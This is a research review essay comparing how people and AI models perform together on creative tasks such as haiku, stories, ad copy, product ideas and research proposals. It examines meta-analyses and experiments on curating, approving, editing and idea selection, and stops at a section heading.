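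Comparing the AI ideas Si chose with those Claude chose is a better way to judge what a curator adds than the main tests, which compare each set only with the experts' ideas. A t-test between the two AI sets, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.04 if each review counts separately and about 0.06 if each idea counts once. Neither figure is corrected for testing several measures, so the evidence that Si chose better than Claude is borderline.

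That test also treats the two sets as separate, although 17 of the 49 ideas are in both. The whole advantage of 0.49 points must therefore come from the other 32, which means the ideas Si added scored about 0.75 points higher on average than the ones they replaced. If the difference is real, one person's judgement produced a substantial improvement.

Si and colleagues used only one curator, who knew both the research field and the aims of the study. They included the curated condition to estimate how good the AI's best ideas could be. A company can't tell from it what to expect from an ordinary employee choosing from the same pool of ideas.

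The experts' ideas also weren't selected in a comparable way. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The AI ideas were the best of about 200 distinct ones on each topic. If each expert had written ten proposals and picked one with a selection accuracy of 0.3, then by the formula for choosing, their overall score could have risen by up to half a point, most of the hand-picked AI ideas' 0.66-point lead. Doing so would have taken each expert about 55 hours. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI saves time, but weaker evidence that people with AI have better ideas than people who can choose among many of their own. Reviewers also scored only written proposals, whose ranking might change once someone carried out the research.

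### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

The haiku and research-idea results both suggest that people and AI do better together than either does alone, but a much larger body of experiments suggests otherwise. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

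| Effects included | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (34 effects) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A small part of the overall loss may come from the method. Measured averages are never exact, and the better of two is more likely to look good partly by chance. If a person and an AI are truly equal, and each average comes from 50 participants or outputs, the better one will look about 0.08 standard deviations too good. An equally good combination would then seem slightly worse.

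Results were better on creation tasks, in which people produce open-ended content, than on decision tasks, in which they choose from a fixed set of options. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not itself significant, and only about a tenth of the effects came from creation tasks. The results are therefore compatible with either a moderate gain or a small loss in creative work.

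Curating has elements of both creation and decision tasks. The whole process produces new content, but the curator's own job is to choose from a set of options. In most of the decision experiments, the AI also recommended an answer, and the person had to decide whether to trust it. A curator with an unranked pool gets no such recommendation. If the software lists its highest-rated options first, the curator's position is much more like that of the people in those experiments.

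Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks do better because they include a lot of routine work. For example, a person can supply the inspiration for an image and leave AI to fill in the details. That is almost the reverse of having AI produce the ideas and a person choose among them. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as generating and curating does. Those three showed a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to establish whether dividing the work helped.

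Whether people or AI did better alone mattered more than the kind of task. When people did better, adding AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone. When AI did better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision.

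If the same pattern holds for creative work, improving models will make complementarity harder to achieve. But a model that produces better ideas than people may not be better at judging them. A curator who could never have written the winning haiku may still recognise it. The case for dividing the work this way depends on who judges better, and comparisons of finished work by people and by AI don't measure that.

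Because the search ended in June 2023, the results describe mostly older systems, many of which only classified images or made predictions.

*Generative AI and Creativity*, a newer meta-analysis, covers the period in which LLMs became common, with a literature search that ran to 2 May 2025. Across 100 comparisons, AI alone was about as creative as people alone (g = −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16). Across 21 comparisons, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.27, from 0.02 to 0.53), which is augmentation. The meta-analysis has no pooled comparison of people using AI with AI alone, so it cannot establish complementarity.

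Subtraction can't reliably show how people with AI compare with AI alone. AI alone is 0.05 below people alone and people with AI are 0.27 above them, which would put the combination 0.32 ahead of AI alone. But the two figures come from largely different studies, with different tasks, people and models. Of the 100 comparisons behind the 0.05 figure, 52 come from a single paper, so that paper's choice of models and tasks strongly affects the average.

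The first figure is also sensitive to missing studies. Small studies with unwelcome results often go unpublished, which skews the published results. A standard correction for this changes the average from −0.05 to 0.36 in AI's favour but leaves the benefit of using AI at 0.27. After correction, AI alone would be slightly ahead of people using it. The correction depends on strong assumptions about the cause of the skew, and the studies vary so much that it may be wrong. Even so, the ranking reverses under a routine check, so it is not a safe basis for deciding how to divide the work.

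The results for individual models are odd in the same way. GPT-4 working alone was more creative than people (g = 0.50), but people who used it gained almost nothing (g = 0.09). People who used the weaker GPT-3.5 gained more (g = 0.59). Different studies tested the two models, so differences in their tasks may explain some of this. People may also often fail to make the best use of a strong model.

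### People with ChatGPT against ChatGPT alone

*Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive, 2024) directly compared people using ChatGPT with ChatGPT alone. The researchers asked 1,250 people in the United States to write a short, creative text about either an invention or a society of the future. Some worked unaided, and 309 could use ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. In May 2023 the researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT-4 and Bard and kept all their responses. More than 3,000 other people rated the texts for creativity from 0 to 10.

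People with access to a chatbot scored 0.50 points higher than people without one. But ChatGPT-4 alone averaged 7.24, while people who used it averaged only 5.84. Someone who picked one of ChatGPT-4's 224 texts at random would have beaten them by 1.4 points on average.

ChatGPT's lead was also large among the best texts. Forty-three percent of its texts were in the top tenth, compared with 10 percent of texts by people with a chatbot and 4 percent of texts by people who worked unaided and did not know they were competing with AI. The 17 highest-rated texts were more mixed, with eight by ChatGPT, six by unaided people and three by people with a chatbot, although ChatGPT had written far fewer texts than the unaided people had.

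Bohren and colleagues suspect that the participants wrote poor prompts. The researchers had asked the chatbots for four "alternative and creative answers", while participants probably just typed in the question. An earlier experiment lends this some support: Gary Charness and Daniela Grieco asked ChatGPT-3.5 a plain question of the same kind, and raters scored its answers below people's. But their weaker model could explain the result just as well.

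Time may have mattered too. People with a chatbot spent an average of about five and a half minutes on the task, slightly less than those without one, which is hardly enough to produce a pool of answers, read them and choose well. They were also free to use the chatbot however they liked, so a participant might have asked for a single answer, or borrowed one phrase and written the rest. The results show that access to a strong model doesn't make people as good as the model, but not that people would choose badly from a pool of its best work.

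The results for Bard were different. Bard alone averaged 4.46, roughly a point below unaided people, while people who used it averaged 5.57, slightly above unaided people. This matches Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that a combination tends to do better than both partners when the person is the stronger one. However, only 39 people used Bard, and they chose it themselves. The researchers also recruited the aided group from people who already had chatbot accounts, so its members may have differed from the unaided writers in other ways.

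ChatGPT's lead over unaided people depended on who was rating. The online raters scored it 1.88 points higher, but five research assistants, two from an art school and three from business schools, scored it only 0.55 points higher. In the assistants' ratings, the benefit of having a chatbot also shrank, to 0.14 points. If a curator's advantage lies in trained taste, an average over thousands of untrained raters may not show it.

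### When does AI count as working alone?

The comparison with ChatGPT "alone" also depends on what counts as a human contribution. In 2023, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues ran a contest for business ideas about the circular economy, which aims to reuse materials instead of throwing them away. *The Crowdless Future?* compared entries from people around the world with ideas from GPT-4. Three hundred evaluators each scored 13 of the 234 ideas.

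Evaluators found the people's ideas more novel, and the most novel ideas were more likely to come from people. They gave GPT-4's ideas higher scores for environmental and financial value. Telling GPT-4 to make each new idea different from its earlier ones increased novelty without reducing value. A company could therefore get a better pool of ideas by combining human and AI ideas, provided its curator doesn't discard the unusual human ones because the AI ones look more practical.

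In 2023, Boussioux and colleagues first described the experiment as a comparison between people and AI. When they published the work in 2024, they called the ideas produced with AI collaborative human-AI efforts, because people had guided the model with their prompts. The more valuable ideas therefore came from AI alone under the first description, but from people working with AI under the second. Under either description, the experiment can't show whether people and AI together do better than each does alone, because that would require a third group.

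By the later definition, the ChatGPT texts in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues also count as collaborative, since the researchers wrote a prompt asking for creative alternatives. The 1.4-point gap would then be between two ways of working with AI: a researcher writing a careful prompt and leaving the output alone, and members of the public using it as they liked for a few minutes. For an employer, this suggests one well-designed prompt may be worth more than giving every employee a chatbot.

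### Teams at work

Laboratory participants usually have no stake in the result beyond a small bonus and know no more about the problem than the raters do. Company teams have a real stake in the result and know more about the problem. Harvard Business Review's *Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity* (2024) describes a study at four companies in Europe and the United States, in which some teams used ChatGPT to solve problems creatively. The teams with ChatGPT had only modestly more ideas than the others, and their solutions were no better overall.

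This agrees with *Generative AI and Creativity*, in which AI helped laypeople (g = 0.65) but made almost no difference to business people (g = −0.02). People who already know a field may have less to gain from a model's suggestions. The company study found no augmentation, but it could not test complementarity because it did not include ChatGPT working alone. It also measured teams that worked with ChatGPT throughout, rather than people choosing among finished candidates. The teams with ChatGPT did become more confident in their ability to solve problems, so their own impressions would have been a poor guide to whether it had helped.

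## What happens when people only approve or edit what AI produces?

Bohren and colleagues let people use a chatbot however they liked, so their experiment can't show which way of using it works best. Finding that out requires assigning people's roles at random. Four research teams did this, with roles that ranged from approving finished text to answering a model's questions.

### Approving a story without adding to it

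Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned the students to three groups. The approvers asked ChatGPT for a list of story ideas, picked one, and then accepted or rejected its outline, draft and edits. They could request unlimited new versions but could not add ideas. The planners thought of a story and outlined it themselves, then had ChatGPT write and edit the text, which they could only accept or send back. In the joint group, students and ChatGPT could both contribute at every stage.

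Two fellow students and two paid raters scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it or how.

| Group | Quality without AI | Quality with AI | Similarity of stories written with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | 4.92 | 4.77 | 0.78 |
| Planners | 4.90 | 5.05 | 0.71 |
| Joint group | 4.77 | 5.03 | 0.74 |

When students used AI, the approvers' stories scored lowest. After adjusting for the students' skill and experience, Hosanagar and Ahn estimated that the planners scored 0.34 points higher than the approvers and the joint group 0.32 points higher, about a quarter of the standard deviation of a single rating. Both p-values were below 0.01, but the analysis treated each story's four ratings as ratings of four separate stories. If these raters agreed no better than those in the car-parts experiment, correcting for this would raise the p-values to about 0.02.

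The approvers also did slightly worse than they had without AI, although a drop of 0.15 points could easily be chance. The other two groups improved. Practice may explain some of that, since everyone used AI on the second day, but the approvers had just as much practice.

The approvers' stories were as original as the planners', but less interesting, by 0.30 points, and less coherent, by 0.46 points. The difference in coherence is surprising, because ChatGPT wrote and edited the text in both groups. It probably arose earlier, in the ideas and outlines. All the students had the same guide to structuring a story in seven parts, but ChatGPT apparently wrote a better story from a student's outline than from its own.

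Approving is a weak form of curating. In the poem experiments, people could compare several finished poems before choosing. The approvers could compare story ideas, but then had to judge each outline and draft one at a time. A student who accepts the first draft has effectively chosen from a pool of one, so choosing adds nothing. The rules also prevented the approvers from contextualising, because they could not tell ChatGPT anything about what the story needed. One student reported struggling to redirect the plot without giving the model any ideas.

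Approving also did not save significantly more time than the other roles. Across the three groups, students reported taking 36 percent less time with ChatGPT than without it. They drafted much faster but spent longer editing. On this evidence, an employer who limited people to approving to save labour would get worse stories in about the same time.

The approvers' stories were also the most alike. The similarity scores in the table compare each story with the average of the others in its group, which gives higher figures than comparing stories in pairs. Stories written without AI scored 0.65, and the planners' stories scored 0.71. The planners used their own ideas, so ChatGPT's writing must account for some of the similarity, and its ideas account for more. Only the approvers' stories became more alike in genre, shifting from the young-adult fiction that students tended to write by themselves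 to fantasy, crime and science fiction.

### Does approving hold back skilled writers?

Hosanagar and Ahn found signs that the best writers lose most when they can only approve, though a company would probably want them as its curators. Each extra point on a student's first story went with 0.24 extra points on the second among the planners, 0.21 in the joint group, and 0.09 among the approvers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Writing skill therefore seemed to make little difference once writers could no longer contribute ideas.

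This experiment can't show how far ChatGPT itself narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers, because no group wrote without AI on both days. Even without AI, all three figures would be well below 1, because four people's ratings of one story are a rough measure of skill, and students who did unusually well the first time would tend to do less well the second. The difference between 0.24 and 0.09 is also not statistically significant (p is about 0.3, going by the published standard errors).

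In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertisements with and without an LLM, then counted the clicks each advertisement got on major social media platforms. Some people used the LLM as a ghostwriter, which produced most of the text, and others used it as a sounding board, which gave feedback on text they had written. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. Feedback improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought them closer in meaning to what experts wrote.

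Clicks are better than ratings in that they record what the audience did, but they are still imperfect, since people may click on an advertisement out of curiosity and buy nothing. Even so, the experts' loss fits the pattern in the story experiment, although the task and the measure of quality were different. Both results suggest that companies should be wary of having their most skilled people approve a model's drafts.

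### Starting from the model's draft

The model's first draft limits what people go on to write, even though editors, unlike approvers, could replace every word. Chen and Chan analysed the texts of the advertisements and attribute the ghostwriter's poor results to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first.

In *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*, McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024) first compared people who wrote a poem alone with people who used specially designed tools to edit a poem by an AI system. The people who wrote alone were more creative. A second study added a group who wrote a poem together with the AI. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, a later paper that cites the experiment, reports that experts gave the co-written poems an average creativity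 score of 14.70, compared with 12.53 for the edited poems (p = 0.026).

McGuire and colleagues found that editing AI's work put people at a disadvantage compared with writing alone, and that co-creating with AI removed this disadvantage. Co-creating is therefore a better way to use AI than editing, but the results don't show that co-creators wrote better poems than they would have written by themselves. The paper's conclusion that people must be co-creators to get the benefits of generative AI is stronger than these results support.

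Using AI as a sounding board avoids anchoring because the person writes first and the model responds. De Chantal, Beaty and colleagues (2025) found that AI feedback on people's own ideas made their work more original in both verbal and visual tasks (*Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*). Some of the gain came from a change in how people judged the originality of their ideas. Here people generate the ideas and AI helps evaluate them, which reverses the usual proposal.

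### Should the model rewrite ideas or ask questions?

*Partnering with Generative AI* provides the best evidence in favour of a small human role. In its car-parts experiment, 486 people recruited online in the UK worked either without AI or with GPT-4.1 in one of four ways.

In the model-led mode, participants typed an idea of up to ten words. GPT-4.1 rewrote it once, in no more than 40 words, to make it more novel, useful and detailed. Participants could edit the result before submitting it.

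In the question mode, participants also began with their own idea. GPT-4.1 then gave them a fact or an analogy, with a question about how it might inspire a different version. Participants chose the best of their ideas, and GPT-4.1 gave them more questions to help them develop it. One person wanted to use car cameras for video calls. After GPT-4.1 gave the fact that the cameras can work in low light and infrared, this person turned the idea into a security system that detects threats.

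The suggestion mode had the same two stages, but GPT-4.1 gave three ready-made suggestions at each stage instead of asking questions. A fourth group could chat with GPT-4.1 freely.

| Way of working | Quality (1–7) | Gain over no AI (d) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 5.71 | 60 |
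| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | – | 0.34 | 6.11 | 57 |

Ideas were significantly better in the model-led and question modes than without AI. The model-led mode had the higher average, but its lead over the question mode could be due to chance (p is about 0.2, calculated from the averages and standard deviations). Suggestions and free chat brought no significant improvement. Free chat is how most people use such models, yet GPT-4.1 helped little in this mode while helping considerably in others.

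People's judgement of the rewrites contributed little to the improvement in the model-led mode. The researchers examined 20 conversations from each mode. In the model-led mode, 18 of the 20 participants (90 percent) accepted the rewrite without adding anything, though the true share could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. In the question mode, all 20 added something substantial of their own. Accepting the rewrite was sensible, given how much GPT-4.1 improved the average idea, but the experiment can't show whether people accepted because they recognised good work or because they weren't checking.

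The model-led mode made ideas more alike, with a diversity score of 0.31, compared with 0.34 for people without AI. The score is the average distance between each idea and the average of the other ideas in its group. The question mode raised diversity to 0.38. Free chat scored equally high, though perhaps partly because some participants strayed from the task.

On the two NASA-TLX questions about workload, participants rated the question mode an average of 19 points higher than the model-led mode, a large difference (d = 0.86), but only about 3 points higher than working without AI. Answering questions was therefore about as demanding as thinking alone, and people came up with better ideas. The suggestion mode was nearly as demanding and did not significantly improve their ideas. A quarter of the participants examined in that mode added nothing to the suggestions, and more than half added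 only details that GPT-4.1 had already supplied.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 640 people, who thought up products costing less than £40 for UK university students. Students rated the ideas. The question mode again improved quality (d = 0.49), while suggestions and free chat again did not. Both of the model-led modes tested this time also improved quality (d = 0.50 and 0.39). In one, GPT-4.1 again rewrote the idea once. In the other, participants picked one of three reworked ideas, then chose between it and two further versions.

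The mode with several versions is a small-scale test of curating, and having a choice made no clear difference to quality. The small gain from choosing may be why. Under the formula for that gain, a person with a selection accuracy of 0.3 who picks from three candidates gains only a quarter of a standard deviation of the quality within the pool. Reworked versions of one idea probably don't differ much in quality, so even a perfect judge would have gained little.

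Some of the second experiment's other results were less clear. Ideas from the question mode were clearly more diverse than those from only one of the two model-led modes, and they were less diverse than those from free chat. Purchase intent did not closely follow rated quality. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 2.51 for the question mode and 2.34 for people without AI. The two model-led modes scored 2.50 and 2.24, but *Partnering with Generative AI* is inconsistent about which was which. Whichever mode scored 2.24, students rated its ideas as better than those of people without AI but were no keener to buy them.

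### Do people feel that the work is theirs?

People who only approve tend to feel detached from the result. One approver in the story experiment felt "super removed from the content of the story" and was "far from proud of" it. On a seven-point scale of satisfaction with the writing process, the approvers scored 0.68 points lower than the planners and 0.58 points lower than the joint group. The planners were more satisfied than they had been when writing without AI. The approvers were not, and they felt they had much less freedom to achieve what they wanted.

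In the car-parts experiment, participants rated their sense of ownership, or how far they felt that the idea was theirs and that they had contributed to it. The question mode scored 5.71, well above the model-led mode at 5.03. That was still 0.4 points below working without AI, so the question mode preserved most of people's sense of ownership but probably not all of it. Free chat scored lowest, at 4.99, even though it gave people the most control over how to use the model, so control over the tool is evidently not enough to make people feel that the result is theirs.

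People may give the AI less credit when they supply the first idea. The approvers in the story experiment, who could not start with an idea of their own, credited ChatGPT with roughly 87 percent of the story. In the second experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI*, participants in one of the model-led modes did start with their own idea. They put the AI's share of the creative thinking at about 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, although it had rewritten their ideas. However, the first figure is for producing the story, while the other is for creative thinking.

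Making the work harder would do little to increase people's sense of ownership. People who reported a higher workload felt slightly more ownership, but workload explained only 3 percent of the variation. Ownership also had almost no relationship with the quality of the idea (a correlation of 0.02), so a company that only wants a good idea could ignore ownership. It matters more if the same people have to carry out the idea, because they may put less effort into one they don't consider their own. Neither experiment followed the work far enough to test this.

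McGuire and colleagues give confidence a larger role, attributing the difference between editors and co-creators partly to creative self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do creative work. Co-creators averaged 4.62 on this measure and editors 3.74, according to the paper on design students. *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration* also found that people's creative confidence fell by around 0.6 standard deviations after they made something with AI, while a control group's did not change significantly.

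The poem study assigned people's roles at random but could not assign their confidence at random. Co-creators may have written better poems because they felt more confident, or felt more confident because their poems were going well. The car-parts experiment gives some reason to doubt that confidence is always important. Confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with the quality of ideas, and the model-led group had the lowest average confidence and the best ideas. Confidence probably matters more when people have to write the text themselves than when a model writes it for them.

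### Why did the smallest human role do worst with stories and best with car parts?

The approvers wrote the worst stories, but in the car-parts experiment the people who did the least, those in the model-led mode, had the highest-rated ideas. The most likely explanation is that the model-led participants supplied the first idea and the approvers did not. In the story experiment, the planners were the closest match to the model-led group, because they also gave the model an idea and then let it do the writing, and they did well too. The poem study is consistent with this explanation, since its editors began with the AI's poem and did badly.

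The story experiment supports this explanation. It randomly assigned people to plan or approve, and both groups used the same model and had the same raters. But the planners also wrote an outline, so it is unclear whether the idea or the outline made the difference. The car-parts experiment doesn't resolve this, because every participant in the model-led mode supplied an idea rather than approving one from GPT-4.1. A person's first idea may matter less for products than for stories, since Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas scored higher on purchase intent than students' ideas.

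The studies also measured different things, which explains some of the conflict. The approvers' stories scored lower on interest and coherence, but the car-parts raters scored only originality and usefulness. The comparison groups differed too. The model-led participants did better than people without AI, while the approvers did clearly worse only when compared with people who used AI in other ways.

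Length is a plausible explanation because a 1,000-word story has more parts that must fit together than a 40-word idea. The approvers' largest deficit was in coherence, which is consistent with this explanation. But advertisements and poems are usually short too, and people did no better when they left the advertisement to a ghostwriter or edited an AI's poem, so a short task is not enough to make a small human role work well. None of the four teams varied only the length of the task, so its effect remains uncertain.

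The strength of the model could also explain the conflict. GPT-4.1 is much stronger than ChatGPT 3.5, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people add less when AI is better than they are. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people who chatted freely with GPT-4.1 had no better ideas than people without it. Scores on a creativity test don't reliably predict the quality of the stories either. Hosanagar and Ahn gave ChatGPT 3.5 a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. It averaged 85.7, compared with 82.3 for the students, yet the students who left the ideas to ChatGPT produced the worst stories.

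Hosanagar and Ahn expect better models to save more time but think they are less likely to change which way of working is best. The second expectation seems optimistic. The planners probably did well because their ideas and outlines were better than ChatGPT 3.5's. If a newer model can plan a story better than a student can, the approvers could do better than the planners. To separate the effect of the model's strength from the effect of who came up with the first idea, researchers would need to have an older and a newer model each develop both people's ideas and its own.

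## How well can people tell which candidates are good?

Having a model generate candidates and a person choose among them makes sense only if the person can tell good candidates from bad ones. The students in Girotra and colleagues' experiment could barely do so with their own ideas. Psychologists studying brainstorming had found the same problem before anyone used LLMs to generate ideas.

### Choosing after a brainstorm

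Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, put 138 students at the University of Amsterdam into groups of three and asked them for ways to improve teaching in the psychology department. Some groups worked together. In the others, the students worked in separate rooms, and Rietzschel combined their lists afterwards. The groups, or the students working alone, then picked and ranked their four best ideas. A trained rater, who did not know which kind of group had produced an idea, scored each one from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. For example, using hypnosis to help students concentrate counted as highly original, and teaching in smaller groups as highly unoriginal.

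In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) found that students who worked apart produced more good ideas than those who worked together, but their favourites were no better. Students who worked apart produced 57 ideas per group, compared with 27 for those who worked together, and 13 of their ideas were above average in both originality and feasibility, compared with 4. Across all the groups, the top-ranked ideas were only about 0.05 points more original than the average idea on the lists they came from, and no more feasible. The number of good ideas on a group's list was unrelated to the originality of its favourites (r = 0.02). The researchers concluded that selection was not significantly better than chance.

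The experiment was large enough to detect even modest skill. Judging by how much the favourites varied, students who chose for originality with an accuracy of 0.3 would have gained roughly 0.3 points, about six times their actual gain.

Other experiments from the period gave mixed results. Putman and Paulus found in 2003, according to Rietzschel, that groups whose members had first generated ideas alone chose more original ones. But the chosen ideas scored only 60 to 70 percent as high as the best ones available. In a similar experiment in 2004, Faure found that having more original ideas to choose from did not lead to better choices.

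### Do people fail to see originality, or avoid it?

Rietzschel had asked the students only for their "best" ideas, so they may have used a different standard from the rater's. Students attending the lectures might sensibly prefer smaller classes to hypnosis, for example. In a follow-up experiment, he gave other people the same lists and told some of them which criteria to use, but those people chose just as poorly as the rest.

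Later experiments suggested that preference was the main cause. In 2010, Rietzschel and the same two co-authors reported that people strongly tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Making people consider the ideas more carefully, by crossing out weak ones first or rating the ideas, did not help. Telling them to choose creative or original ideas did make their choices more original, but it also left them less satisfied, and the ideas they chose were rated less effective. People can therefore recognise originality to some extent when asked to, but they usually prefer other qualities and may have good reasons for doing so.

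De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency novelty-averse evaluation and attribute it to mental shortcuts. People associate novelty with impracticality, and the possible loss from a strange idea feels larger than the possible gain. These shortcuts work well in stable conditions, because most odd ideas fail, but they work badly when a company needs something new.

Uncertainty seems to strengthen people's aversion to creative ideas. According to *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations*, Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo argued in 2012 that people who say they want creativity often reject creative ideas to reduce uncertainty. In two experiments, they made some participants feel uncertain or less tolerant of uncertainty, then used a timed word-sorting test to detect associations that people might not admit to. Those participants showed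 a bias against creativity relative to practicality, which made it harder for them to recognise a creative idea. Choosing from a large pool for a real product usually involves a lot of uncertainty, so a curator at work may be more cautious than a student in a laboratory.

Evaluators choosing which of a company's ideas to fund can also be cautious. Krieger (2022), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied an internal start-up programme at one of the world's largest drug companies. Evaluators scored early-stage ideas on five attributes and then divided money among them. They gave less to ideas with uneven scores than to ideas with even ones, so ideas they considered risky but potentially transformational tended to get less money than safer ones.

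This penalty isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose one idea scores 9 for potential and 3 for feasibility, and another scores 6 for both. Their averages are equal, but Kim and Runco's creativity score also favours the second idea, at 6 against about 5.2. With equal weights, that score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. A drug must both work and be possible to make, so a very low score on either can rule it out. We can't tell from Krieger's evidence on evaluators' preferences whether the ideas they passed over would have done better.

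Curators also often have to trade novelty against feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots expert ratings of research proposals and finds that the more novel ones tend to be rated less feasible. It finds a similar pattern in ideas by newer models, including GPT-5.4, where no prompting method came first on both originality and feasibility.

People may choose more cautiously when they expect to carry out an idea themselves. In a randomised field experiment in primary schools, *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* found that children were less likely to choose original ideas when they expected to build them later. If adults behave the same way, a company would get bolder choices from people who don't have to do the work, although those people probably know less about what it involves.

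People may know more about originality than their deliberate choices show. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020) describes two experiments in which some people chose ideas intuitively and others deliberated. The intuitive choosers were faster, and only they picked ideas that were more creative and original than the pool's average. Their choices were no more useful than the deliberate ones, so intuition seems to reduce the aversion to novelty without improving judgement in general.

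ZME Science reports that when the researcher Justin Berg gave people more time to develop their own early ideas, the one they had initially ranked second tended to turn out the most creative. The second-ranked ideas were also more abstract than the first-ranked ones, and a concrete idea looks better early on because its owner has already worked out more of it. This gives curators a reason to develop two or three candidates before choosing one. AI candidates may not show the same pattern, because a model can give a poor idea as much detail as a good one.

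### Does fluent writing mislead evaluators?

LLMs could make these problems worse. De Freitas and colleagues argue that evaluators often treat ease of reading as a sign of merit, and that nearly everything an LLM writes is easy to read. Evaluators would then accept polished but mediocre ideas and remain biased against unusual ones.

The most direct test gives this claim little support. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, rewording students' product ideas in GPT-4's style made no clear difference to purchase intent.

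The test doesn't rule out the effect in other settings. MBA students probably write clearly already, and the raters were consumers judging short descriptions. A manager tired from reading dozens of proposals may rely more on the quality of the prose, and an engineer's rough notes may gain more from rewriting than a student's pitch does.

De Freitas and colleagues recommend putting all ideas into one format before anyone scores them, hiding their source, and possibly having a model rewrite them all in the same style. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing even if the effect is small. But it removes only differences in wording. Readers can also favor an idea because the proposed study sounds ambitious or the promised result sounds impressive, and rewriting doesn't change what was proposed or promised.

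### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas?

Si and colleagues compared research ideas by experts with ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers preferred Claude's, even though an LLM had rewritten every idea in the same style. To find out whether Claude's ideas were really better, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry them out in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

The 43 researchers named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each an idea on one of those topics. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 received one of Claude's, without knowing which. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. They spent an average of 103 hours (113 on experts' ideas and 94 on Claude's). They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. Another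 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from, and each project received four or five reviews.

| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
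| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures before the work began, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each measure, while the experts' ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the others. The difference in losses was statistically significant on every measure.

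It is less certain whether the experts' ideas ended up better. When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the experts' ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but four reviews of the same project are not independent tests of an idea. When each project counted once, none of the differences was significant. Neither group scored well. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major AI conference, and 3 meant clear rejection.

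Poor work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for how faithfully they followed the original idea. The researchers made about three changes to each idea in both groups.

Some changes did hurt the AI ideas. Claude often proposed studies with native speakers or other experts, and in six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One reviewer of a proposal had praised its planned analysis with native speakers as a potential major contribution. After the change, a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody could tell whether the method worked. But when Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of experts' ideas.

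The reviewers' focus changed more. Those who read the proposals often assumed the method would work, and some wrote that the idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Those who read the papers could see the results, and one gave a low score because a complicated method for producing empathetic replies did not clearly improve on simply asking the model to be empathetic. Reviewers of the papers also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing power, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

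Anyone could find other problems by checking the written proposals. One AI proposal, for example, called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset, but the researcher found that the dataset did not exist.

### Is the fall due to AI or to the way the ideas were chosen?

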